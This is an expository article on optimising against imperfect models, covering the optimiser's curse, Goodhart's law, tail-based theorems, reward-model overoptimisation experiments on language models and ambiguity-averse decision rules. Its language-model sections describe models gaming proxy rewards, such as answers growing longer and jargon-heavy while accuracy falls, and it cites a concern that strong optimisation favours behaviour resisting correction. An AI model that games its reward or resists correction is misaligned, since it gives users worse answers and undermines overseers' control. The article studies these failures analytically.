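# Optimising against a model that is only partly trusted: Goodhart effects, ambiguity aversion and relative-entropy penalties

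## Background: planning with a model that may be wrong

In model-based planning, an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the one with the best predicted result. The predictions come from a probability model, which is nearly always an approximation because someone fitted it to limited data or simplified it so that the computation would finish. An action can score high because it is good or because the model overestimates its result, so a search for the highest score favours both kinds of action. Errors unrelated to the choice would instead sometimes hurt the agent a little and sometimes help it a little. Decision analysts, economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have run into this problem, mostly under different names, and have proposed ways for an agent to use a model without fully trusting it.

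Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describe the simplest optimiser as "arg max", an operation that takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. For a planning agent that function is an expectation. Write $p(s \mid a)$ for the probability of outcome $s$ after action $a$, and $r(s)$ for the reward attached to that outcome. The agent then picks

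$$a^\dagger = \arg\max_a V(a), \qquad V(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\, r(s).$$

Here $p$ is the reference model, which the agent plans with and regards as an approximation. The true value of an action, $V^*(a)$, has the same form as $V(a)$ but uses the true probabilities and the true goal. The gap between $V$ and $V^*$ matters to the agent at $a^\dagger$, the action it will take. That gap can be large even when the average gap over all actions is small.

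### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Suppose the agent can bet on a coin toss, winning one unit on heads and losing one on tails. If it knows the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the bet is worth 0.2 on average. Economists use the term *risk* for cases like this, where the agent knows the probabilities but not the outcome.

Now someone draws the coin from an urn. The agent knows that some coins in the urn land heads with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, but not the proportions. The bet's expected payoff is 0.2 or −0.2, depending on the coin. The agent faces *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which model in a known set is right, without one trusted probability distribution over the set. By contrast, an agent willing to put probability ½ on each kind of coin can average the two, and for a single toss it will treat the coin from the urn exactly like a coin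 it knows to be fair. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) derives this indifference from the standard axioms of expected utility. An ambiguity-averse agent instead prefers actions whose value depends less on which model is right. For instance, it may use the maxmin rule, which picks the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set.

In the remaining case, a machine behind a screen replaces the coin and prints "heads" or "tails" by a rule the agent has never considered. It might repeat its last output nine times out of ten, or print the opposite of whatever the agent bet on. No mixture of 0.6 coins and 0.4 coins behaves like that. This is *misspecification*, which means that none of the models the agent considers is the true one. With the urn coin, the agent finds out which kind it holds by watching for long enough. More data help much less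 here, because the agent can learn at best which coin the machine most resembles.

Hansen and Sargent define ambiguity as doubt about the *prior*, the distribution over models, and misspecification as doubt about the *likelihood*, the distribution of the data under a given model. They distinguish four decision makers: one with a single prior over a set of models, one who evaluates prospects under a set of priors, one who has a single known model but fears that an unknown model close to it is correct, and one who doubts both the prior and the likelihood.

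Demski and Garrabrant give a reason why no real agent can reduce misspecification to ambiguity by enlarging its set of hypotheses until the set includes the truth. An agent that lives inside its world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and the true world falls outside its hypotheses. They contrast such an agent with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and therefore has the truth among its hypotheses whenever its world is computable.

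### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Take a number of options that are all truly worth exactly 0. The agent estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average the winner looks like this:

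| Options compared | Apparent value of the best-looking one | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0 |

The values for 3 and 10 options are from Smith and Winkler. No exact formula exists for general $n$, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, so the entry for 100 comes from a polynomial fitted there. For the two largest entries, one can use the approximation $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$, which Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) proposed for samples of up to $10^8$ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. When errors are normal, going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations, but growth is not this slow for errors in general.

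The proof takes one line, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let $\tilde v_i$ be the estimate and $v_i$ the true value of option $i$, let $i^\dagger$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^\dagger} - v_{i^\dagger} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^\dagger} - v_j \;\ge\; \tilde v_j - v_j .$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than $j$, and the right one holds because no estimate exceeds that of $i^\dagger$. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages zero or more. The argument does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

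The size of the effect does depend on whether the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent then picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors are always equal, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. In planning, an error that raises every action's score equally therefore doesn't affect the choice, but errors that favour some actions over others can.

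Differences in true value shrink the curse, though less than first reported. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the original article gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because the simulation had contained an error. The agent picks the truly best of the three options 73% of the time.

Disappointment is also different from loss. In the table above, the agent expects too much but loses nothing by its choice, because every alternative was also worth 0. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments after randomised experiments, separates the two by comparing the winner's estimated value first with its true value and then with the true value of the best option. The difference between these two gaps is the regret, the payoff given up by choosing wrongly, which is zero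 exactly when the agent has picked the best option.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The agent starts from a prior over true values, treats each estimate as a noisy measurement, and ranks the options by their posterior means. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ is multiplied by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. An option that looks worth 3 with $\sigma = 2$ falls to 0.6, while one that looks worth 2 with $\sigma = 0.5$ falls only to 1.6, so the agent now prefers the option it understands better. With the right prior and noise distribution, the curse disappears. Ben-Haim fairly objects that somebody has to supply those distributions. An agent unsure of its prior still faces ambiguity, and if its errors don't follow the assumed noise distribution, its model is still misspecified.

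### Goodhart's law

A wider family of failures goes by the name of the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, on British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody relies on it to steer the system. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relation to the goal:

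- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, yet the tallest player is not the best one.
- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy occur in conditions where the old relation no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was built for, so a link between measured wind and damage, learnt in ordinary weather, fails in a storm.
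- Causal: the intervention itself changes the relation. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind also alters the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy. In the (possibly apocryphal) story from colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The optimiser's curse is the regressional case. If the goal and the noise are both standard normal and the proxy is their sum, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, which is still better than the 1.5 expected from an option that scores 3. The extremal case is worse, because pushing the proxy higher can reduce the true value. A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects to grouping these cases together, arguing that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about and that "adversarial"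 is too broad a category to be of much use. The objection has some force as history, but for an agent that plans with a model, the regressional variant is the baseline, since it occurs with any inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how much the agent loses depends on how often extreme errors occur.

### Wrong rewards and wrong predictions

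The score $V(a)$ has two ingredients, and either can be wrong.

An error in $r$ means that the agent predicts the outcome correctly but values it wrongly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models, where developers often train a reward model, a network that estimates how good an answer is, and then optimise against it. Suppose longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself, and optimisation then yields longer answers that are no better. The error is entirely in the proxy reward, the learned score that stands in for the true goal.

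If $p$ is wrong, the agent values outcomes correctly but mispredicts which ones will follow. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They constructed the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method (fit a model of employment, optimise the assignment, evaluate the result with the model) nevertheless produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimates of this size when there are no gains, but it doesn't prove that the real gains are spurious. One of the teams behind the published estimates has since produced estimates without a predictive model, to establish gains rigorously.

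The usual defence is sample splitting, which fits one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. This works against pure noise, because the second model does not share the errors that led the optimiser to its choice. Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail when both models share a bias, either because the model family is too simple or because of regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are thin. Such a bias can be tiny on the historical data but large on the cases that a new policy reaches. If the model family is too simple, even infinite data will not remove the bias.

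An agent's predictions and its reward can both be wrong, and remedies differ in which of these errors they address. An agent that doubts its predictions can check how a plan would perform if the outcomes had different probabilities. This helps little when the reward is faulty, because a worthless outcome with a high score keeps that score whatever its probability. An agent that stays close to some familiar behaviour limits its exposure to both errors, but doesn't find out which one it faces.

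### Relative entropy

To speak of a model "close to" the reference model one needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same outcomes,

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)} .$$

The relative entropy of $q$ with respect to $p$ is the average log-likelihood ratio between $q$ and $p$ when $q$ generates the data. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

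Let the reference model $p$ be a fair coin and let $q$ give heads probability 0.8. Then

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 .$$

If the model $p$ is a fair coin, the distance $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.020 for a coin $q$ with heads probability 0.6 and 0.082 for one with 0.7, so small departures incur little penalty, and the penalty grows roughly with the square of the departure. The order of the arguments matters, since for the 0.8 coin $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.193 while $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.223. If $q$ allows an outcome that $p$ rules out, $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is infinite, and an agent that only considers models at a finite distance from $p$ will never consider that outcome.

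Relative entropies add up over independent tosses. After 100 tosses of the 0.6 coin, the log-likelihood ratio against a fair coin averages 2.0, which corresponds to odds of about 7.5 to 1 in favour of the true coin. After 10 tosses it averages 0.2, and the two coins are nearly impossible to tell apart. Relative entropy therefore measures how easily data can reveal that the reference model is wrong. The same formula measures a change of model when applied to distributions over outcomes, and a change in the agent's policy when applied to distributions over actions.

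### Three ways to add up reward

Most planning covers many steps, with a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and the agent needs a rule for combining these rewards into one number. With a *finite horizon*, the agent adds up the rewards through a fixed last step $T$, as AIXI does in Demski and Garrabrant's presentation. With a *discounted* horizon, it adds up rewards over infinitely many steps but weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The *average reward* is the undiscounted long-run reward per step, $\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$.

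A plan that gives a reward of 10 at the first step and nothing afterwards can be better or worse than one that gives 1 at every step, depending on how the objective weighs future reward. Over 5 steps the first plan earns 10 and the second earns 5, but over 20 steps the second earns 20. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.8$ and no time limit, the second plan is worth 5, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ it is worth 20, while the first is worth 10 in both cases. Under average reward, the initial reward has no effect, however large it is. Likewise, a disaster at the start from which the agent fully recovers leaves its average reward unchanged, while a slight error that recurs at every step lowers the average by the full amount lost per step.

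## Why stronger optimisation makes a model's errors cost more

A planner scores an action $a$ by its value under the reference model, $M = V(a)$. This score equals the action's true value $G = V^*(a)$ plus an error $\xi$, so $M = G + \xi$. Optimising harder means choosing actions with higher $M$, by searching more of them or by keeping a smaller fraction. The relevant quantity is the average $G$ among high-scoring actions, because the agent receives $G$.

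### Normal errors

Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normal with mean 0, and that their variances are $a$ and $b$. An action with score $m$ and true value $g$ must have the error $m-g$, and this combination has a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2a} - \frac{(m-g)^2}{2b}\right).$$

For a fixed $m$ the exponent is quadratic in $g$, so the true values behind the score $m$ again follow a normal distribution, and its mean lies where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g/a = (m-g)/b$, and hence

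$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{a}{a+b}\, m .$$

If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, on average 80% of any score reflects the goal. The average overestimate grows from 0.4 at a score of 2 to 1 at a score of 5, but the option with the higher score is still the better choice. With errors like these, the agent should search as widely as its resources allow and discount the scores it finds.

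*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows goal and error to have a covariance $c$, which changes the coefficient to $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, a covariance of 0.4 lowers the real share of a high score from 80% to 68%. A covariance of −0.4 raises it to 133%, because good actions then tend to have negative errors, so the score understates them. Optimising the score lowers the expected goal value only if $a + c$, the covariance between score and goal, is negative, which means the two were negatively correlated before any optimisation.

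The score does eventually become useless for ranking the finalists. Above a high threshold the scores bunch together, while the true values behind any one score stay as spread out as before, with variance $ab/(a+b)$ in the independent case. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the finalists therefore falls to zero as the threshold rises, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}$ when the agent keeps the top fraction $\alpha$.

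### Errors with thicker tails

A high score can come from an unusually good action or a large error, and the tails of the two distributions determine the likely mixture. If goal and error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from a goal of 4 plus an error of 4 as from a goal of 0 plus an error of 8, so high scores nearly always contain substantial real value. With heavy tails, a single extreme value is more likely than two moderately extreme ones, so nearly all of the score comes from whichever quantity has the thicker tail.

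Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, state this as a theorem for independent errors. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the goal's tail is thinner by more than a linear factor, then the average goal among actions with $M \ge m$ approaches the average over all actions as $m$ grows, so in the limit the agent does no better on average than choosing at random. If the error's upper tail is thinner than an exponential and the goal is unbounded, the average goal instead grows without limit. The proofs are in a technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

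An independent error can't make the selected actions worse, on average, than random ones. An action with goal value $g$ passes the threshold $m$ if its error is at least $m - g$. The chance of that never falls as $g$ rises, so selection never favours worse actions.

Two examples, both based on cases in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, show what can happen above that floor. In both, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first, the error is exponential with mean 0.1. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the actions that pass have an average goal of 0.9. Raising the threshold further does not change that average, because an exponential error is memoryless and so every action's chance of passing falls by the same factor.

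If the error follows a power law with density proportional to $x^{-3.5}$, a perfect action is 2.8 times as likely as a worthless one to pass a threshold of 3, but only 1.09 times as likely to pass a threshold of 30. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the actions that pass therefore increases at first, then falls back towards 0.5. Among these actions, a higher score even predicts a lower goal. A worthless action needs a larger error to pass, and power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. At the threshold of 3, worthless actions that pass have an average score of 5, and perfect ones 4.33.

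For a bounded goal and an error with a power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that further selection starts to do harm when the fraction of actions kept is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, the agent should keep roughly the top half and select no further. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the goal being bounded. If the goal also has a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, selection can go much further before it does harm. In one of their examples the ratio is 1 to 256, but the average goal starts to fall only when the agent keeps about one action in four million. If the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, the correlation between score and goal among the actions kept approaches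 1 as selection becomes stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the outcomes into four classes, according to what happens as the threshold rises without limit:

| Goodhart effect | Score and goal among the finalists | Average goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stay positively correlated | reaches its maximum | heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | correlation falls to zero | reaches its maximum | normal goal and error |
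| Weak | any | stays below its maximum | bounded goal, exponential error |
| Strong | any | falls to its minimum | error largest where the goal is lowest |

The two papers define "strong" differently. The 2024 paper uses it for any case in which further optimisation does harm, including a bounded goal with a power-law error. The 2025 paper classes the bounded-goal case as weak, because the goal's average value only falls back to 0.5, and a strong effect requires an error that depends on the goal.

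### Errors that depend on the goal

Assuming independence simplifies proofs, but the assumption is hard to believe in applications. A critical review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate that people are happy. In a world full of lifeless imitations, smiling faces would no longer indicate happiness, and the error would not resemble random noise added to human happiness. Thomas and Kwa concede the point for plans, since a more elaborate plan probably has larger effects and is also harder to evaluate.

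Dependence between the error and the goal can be ruinous even if checks for bias and noise, made separately among good and bad actions, find nothing wrong with the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls without limit.

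Thick error tails aren't a reliable warning either. Majka and El-Mhamdi study an exponentially distributed goal whose error tends to be large when the goal is small. The average goal above a threshold $m$ then shrinks like $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. With $\eta = 1$ and $m = 10$, that is about 0.01 for $b = 3$ and 0.0001 for $b = 5$, so the thinner tail leads to a lower average goal. This single example is enough to refute the rule that thinner error tails are always safer.

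A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is closer to ordinary planning, because its error lies in the predictive model. A recommender system shows content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the system has shown before. The designer tests 100,000 versions of the system on a model of the user that underestimates this drift. Predicted and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, which many evaluators would call good. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, has a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer this as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommender systems.

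### The Bayesian reply and its limit

A Bayesian will object that all these failures come from using the raw scores, and that the agent should shrink them first, as Smith and Winkler propose. In the Gaussian case, this means multiplying each score by $a/(a+b)$.

The correction also grows as the agent searches more options, even if the agent doesn't count them. Suppose the goal and the error each have variance 1. The best of 10 options then scores about 2.2 and the agent subtracts 1.1, whereas the best of a million scores about 6.9 and the agent subtracts 3.4. An agent with no prior can get a similar effect by subtracting a multiple of each option's standard error and raising that multiple as the number of close competitors grows.

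With other error distributions, the correct adjustment may not be a constant factor. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through several cases, including one in which the errors are normal but their standard deviation varies at random from action to action. The expected true value then rises with the score up to a point and declines towards the prior mean after that, because a very high score is mostly evidence of a noisy measurement. A Bayesian agent would therefore pass over the actions with the highest scores.

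To do so, it needs the right error distribution. Suppose the agent halves every score, on the assumption that goal and error both have variance 1. That is correct for 999 actions in a thousand, but for the remaining one the error has a standard deviation of 10. The results, calculated for this example, are:

| Options searched | Value the agent expects after shrinking | True value |
|---|---|---|
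| 100 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that knew about the faulty measurements would choose an action scoring about 5 from the million, worth 2.4 on average. An agent that doesn't know about them is unlikely to discover its mistake through ordinary checks. The overall standard deviation of the errors is 1.05, close to the 1 it assumed. A test on a thousand randomly chosen actions has a 37% chance of including no faulty measurements, whereas a search for high scores reliably finds them.

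This example counts as benign in the table of Goodhart effects because all the errors have normal tails, so the true value must eventually rise again. But no feasible search would find an action scoring about 170, which the agent would need to get the true value back to 1.7, so theorems about the limit can be a poor guide to searches of realistic size.

Demski makes the general case against the Bayesian reply in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). A weighted average of imperfect value functions is itself an imperfect value function, and the agent will optimise it. Including the true function in the average doesn't guarantee a good result, because its weight only determines how much gain under the other functions offsets a loss under the true one. The agent will accept a terrible result under the true function if the others gain enough. A commenter on the post points out that this depends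 on the shape of the functions. If the true function drops steeply whenever something important runs out, those losses will greatly lower the average even when its weight is low. Demski accepts that such information helps but doubts that it removes the problem.

He sees more promise in calibration, which requires that nobody could systematically improve the agent's estimates by raising or lowering them. If a calibrated learner's estimates have often been too high, it will lower them, even if the truth is not among its hypotheses. A Bayesian learner may never do so in that case. However, an agent becomes calibrated through experience, and it has little experience of extreme scores.

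The *AISC team report* points out that expected value under estimated beliefs is itself a proxy. Placing a distribution over possible beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because expected value under that distribution is also a proxy. Shrinkage is still worth doing because it removes the errors that the agent has modelled correctly, but it doesn't justify unlimited search.

### Measurements on language models

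Whether the errors in real scores are harmless or harmful has to be tested, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported the standard experiment in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, its OpenAI team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. The team then optimised a GPT-3-type language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

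They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. For both, the team measured how far the policy had moved by the relative entropy $D$ between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set $d = \sqrt{D}$. For best-of-$n$ they computed $D = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives as an upper bound. The gold scores fitted these curves:

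$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. To take an invented case, if $\alpha$ were four times $\beta$, best-of-$n$ would peak at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, and more training data also gave higher gold scores. A language model of 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same $D$ as one of 1.2 billion.

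The team chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the curve then correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure, since it has an infinite slope at the origin and the team settled on it after trying several alternatives.

The simplest account of the errors, a normally distributed goal with independent normal noise, cannot explain this downturn, because the gold score would then have to rise whenever the proxy score does. The team therefore attributes the downturn, and hence $\beta$, mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Adding a relative-entropy penalty to the reward made the gold score level off sooner without improving the score reached at a given distance, although the team warns that this result may depend on training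 settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that such a penalty can fail altogether when the errors are heavy-tailed.

One remedy is to collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy during optimisation. If the reinforcement-learning curve applies again in each of $k$ rounds, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports these diminishing gains from retraining. The original work calculated them from the fitted curve rather than measuring them in an experiment.

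*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and confirms the general picture while revising the details. Performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log N, D\}}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $D$ the allowed relative entropy. The fit explains 97% to 99% of the variance. While $D$ is smaller than $\log N$, the gain is proportional to $d = \sqrt{D}$, as in the leading term $\alpha d$ of the 2022 best-of-$n$ curve. Once $D$ exceeds $\log N$, further optimisation brings no gain without more data, and because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in data extends the useful range of $D$ by only a fixed amount.

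The rise and fall is only one possible shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that includes three others: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy fell almost immediately in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, at a relative entropy below 0.01. That sample is small, but after the full training run 141 of 320 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The relative entropy may be an average per token, which training software often logs, and the figure for a whole answer would then be hundreds of times larger. Even so, the result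 fits the suggestion from the 2022 experiment that a small, well-aimed change of policy can alter behaviour a great deal.

### Can the turning point be known in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate beforehand the turning point after which more optimisation does harm. Training never finds the exact optimum of its objective, because models, data and computing time are finite, and the objective never fully captures what the developer wants. Some discrepancy between goal and proxy is therefore certain, and its effect under strong optimisation depends on the tail of its distribution. That tail is unknowable because nobody can write the goal down formally. When a system is meant to satisfy complex human preferences, the discrepancy can grow in many directions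 that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so a strong Goodhart effect is the plausible default.

The two gaps are easy to accept, but they give the conclusion little support. A constant offset, which doesn't change the agent's choice, would also count as a gap, and so would normal noise. The conclusion depends on the claims that the tail is unknowable and that it is probably bad.

The second claim is weaker. Maier and colleagues hold that a strong effect can be avoided only if the proxy's error has a thinner tail than the goal, but the results they build on don't support this. An exponential error has a thicker tail than a bounded goal, yet if the two are independent, further optimisation only stops helping. If they are dependent, tail thickness doesn't determine whether a strong effect occurs. The proxy leaves many directions unconstrained, which is a good reason to worry but doesn't show that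 a strong effect is the default.

The claim about unknowable tails is better founded, though not for the reason given. People can often judge an outcome without a formal definition of what they want, and a developer can pay them to judge a sample of optimised outputs. The best-of-$n$ prediction from 1,000 to 60,000 samples shows that extrapolating from such data sometimes works. But rare, large errors, such as the one faulty measurement in a thousand, are almost undetectable in moderate samples, so a developer can estimate the turning point but can't be sure of it before passing it. This uncertainty matters more if the damage is irreversible. Maier and colleagues expect that it will be in capable systems, because strong optimisation also favours behaviour that resists correction.

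These arguments don't show where the limit on optimisation should be. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but a margin has to be measured from a point they say nobody can locate. Relative entropy can't serve as a common unit either, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher relative entropy than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain. A more workable rule would allow optimisation only as far as people have directly checked the results, and extend the limit as they check more.

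## Choosing against a set of models: ambiguity aversion and robust optimisation

An agent can consider how its plan would turn out if its model were wrong, even when nobody can check the plan before the agent acts on it. To do this, it needs more than one model and a rule for choosing an action when the best action differs between models. Economists developed such rules in response to a puzzle about betting.

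### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns with 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second also holds only red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins a prize if the colour matches. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but strictly prefer to bet on the first urn.

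No single probability of red in the second urn fits these choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red in the first urn must think that red has a chance below ½ in the second. By the same reasoning, black must also have a chance below ½, but the two chances have to add up to 1. According to Hansen and Sargent, Ellsberg complained that Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility seems to contain no concept of uncertainty distinct from risk.

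Now suppose the player thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, and values each bet by its lowest chance of winning. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.3 in the second urn and 0.5 in the first, so it makes sense to choose the first urn for both colours.

### The maxmin rule

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences fit this way of valuing bets. The agent has a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions over the states of the world, and gives action $a$ the value

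$$L(a) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(a)],$$

where $u(a)$ is the utility of the action, which depends on the state. It takes the action with the highest $L(a)$. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. The preferences also determine $C$ uniquely, unless the agent is indifferent between all actions.

Expected utility theory shares most of these axioms but has a stronger independence axiom, which requires that an agent who prefers $f$ to $g$ also prefers a mixture of $f$ with any third bet $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if $h$ pays the same in every state, and call the weaker axiom *certainty-independence*.

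Ellsberg's second urn shows what the change permits. The player is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black. Each can be mixed with a bet on black by letting a fair coin decide which of the two bets counts. Mixing black with black leaves the chance of winning unknown, while mixing red with black gives a one-half chance whatever the urn contains. A player who dislikes ambiguity prefers the second mixture. The full independence axiom forbids this preference, but the weaker axiom allows it because it covers only mixtures with a constant payment, which can't offset the ambiguity of another bet. A further axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that a mixture of two equally good bets is never worse than either.

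For a case closer to planning, take a farmer with two rainfall models. One gives a wet year probability 0.7 and the other gives it 0.5. The invented payoffs are in units of utility:

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Expected, wetter model | Expected, drier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| Maize | 6.5 | 4 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Millet | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

A farmer who gives the models equal weight expects 6 from rice and 5.5 from maize, and plants rice. So does anyone who gives the wetter model a weight above one sixth. The maxmin rule picks maize, because its lowest expected payoff is 5.25, compared with 5 for rice and 4.8 for millet. Since the rule compares expected payoffs, the zero that rice earns in a dry year isn't enough to rule it out. A farmer who looked only at the worst outcome would plant millet.

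We can't tell which rule the farmer follows from a single decision to plant maize, because an expected-utility maximiser who was nearly sure of the drier model would plant it too. We need a pattern of several choices, such as Ellsberg's, to tell the rules apart.

### A cost for each model

The maxmin rule takes every model in $C$ at full strength and ignores a model that lies just outside. A more general rule, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatised in 2006 under the name *variational preferences*, gives every model $p$ a cost $c(p)$:

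$$V(a) = \min_{p}\big\{ E_p[u(a)] + c(p) \big\}.$$

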